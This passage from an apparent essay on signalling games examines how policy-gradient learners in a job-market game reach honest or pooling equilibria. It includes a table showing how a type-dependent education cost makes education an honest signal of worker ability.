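The job-market game is a better test, because education is worth getting only if the employer responds to it. Every run converged, some to honest signalling and others to pooling. The starting point, rather than the choice of algorithm, determined which outcome a run reached.

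Partly honest equilibria were much harder for these learners to reach than for Wagner's populations under the best-response dynamics. Three of the four algorithms failed in a game whose only equilibrium is partly honest and involves randomising. The fourth, which adjusts each step using a prediction of the next slope, reached that equilibrium in every run with two types of speaker. With four types, it succeeded in 82 per cent of runs from random starting points.

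### Can unequal costs supply the first meaning?

In the two-state model with common interests, learners that follow the exact slopes can't leave D = E = 0, but with a type-dependent cost they can. In an example with the same wages and costs as before, only 40 per cent of workers are able. Both types begin by buying an education half the time, and the employer begins by paying the high wage half the time, whether or not the worker has an education.

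The table applies the simplest of Sahitaj and colleagues' algorithms, a form of policy gradient, with their step size. Each entry is a probability.

| Updates | Able worker buys an education | Less able worker buys one | High wage with an education | High wage without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
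| 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Education brings no benefit at first, so both types of worker get less of it, but less able workers cut back three times as fast. After one update, an educated worker is 82 per cent likely to be able. The employer begins to reward education while some able workers are still getting it, and by the ninth update signalling is fully honest. If education cost both types 1, they would cut back at the same speed. Education would never become evidence of ability, and nobody would get it after the fourth update.

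The unequal cost worked only because workers were already buying education that gained them nothing. If both types start by buying education 10 per cent of the time, both stop after a single update, before the employer has any reason to treat educated workers differently. The calculation also makes learning easy for the employer by assuming it knows exactly how likely an educated worker is to be able, even when few workers are educated. An employer that had to learn this from experience would need more time, and able workers would meanwhile be giving up on education.

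Workers may also stop using a signal that the employer understands, if they gain too little from it. When 60 per cent of workers are able, as in Sahitaj and colleagues' version, the employer comes to trust education completely by the second update. But it also pays the high wage more and more often to workers without an education, since most of them are able. Able workers then have too little to gain from signalling, so they stop by the sixth update.

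A type-dependent cost can therefore keep a signal honest once the listener understands it, and it can push early experiments towards the honest meaning. But it doesn't make the agents experiment, so the start-up problem remains.
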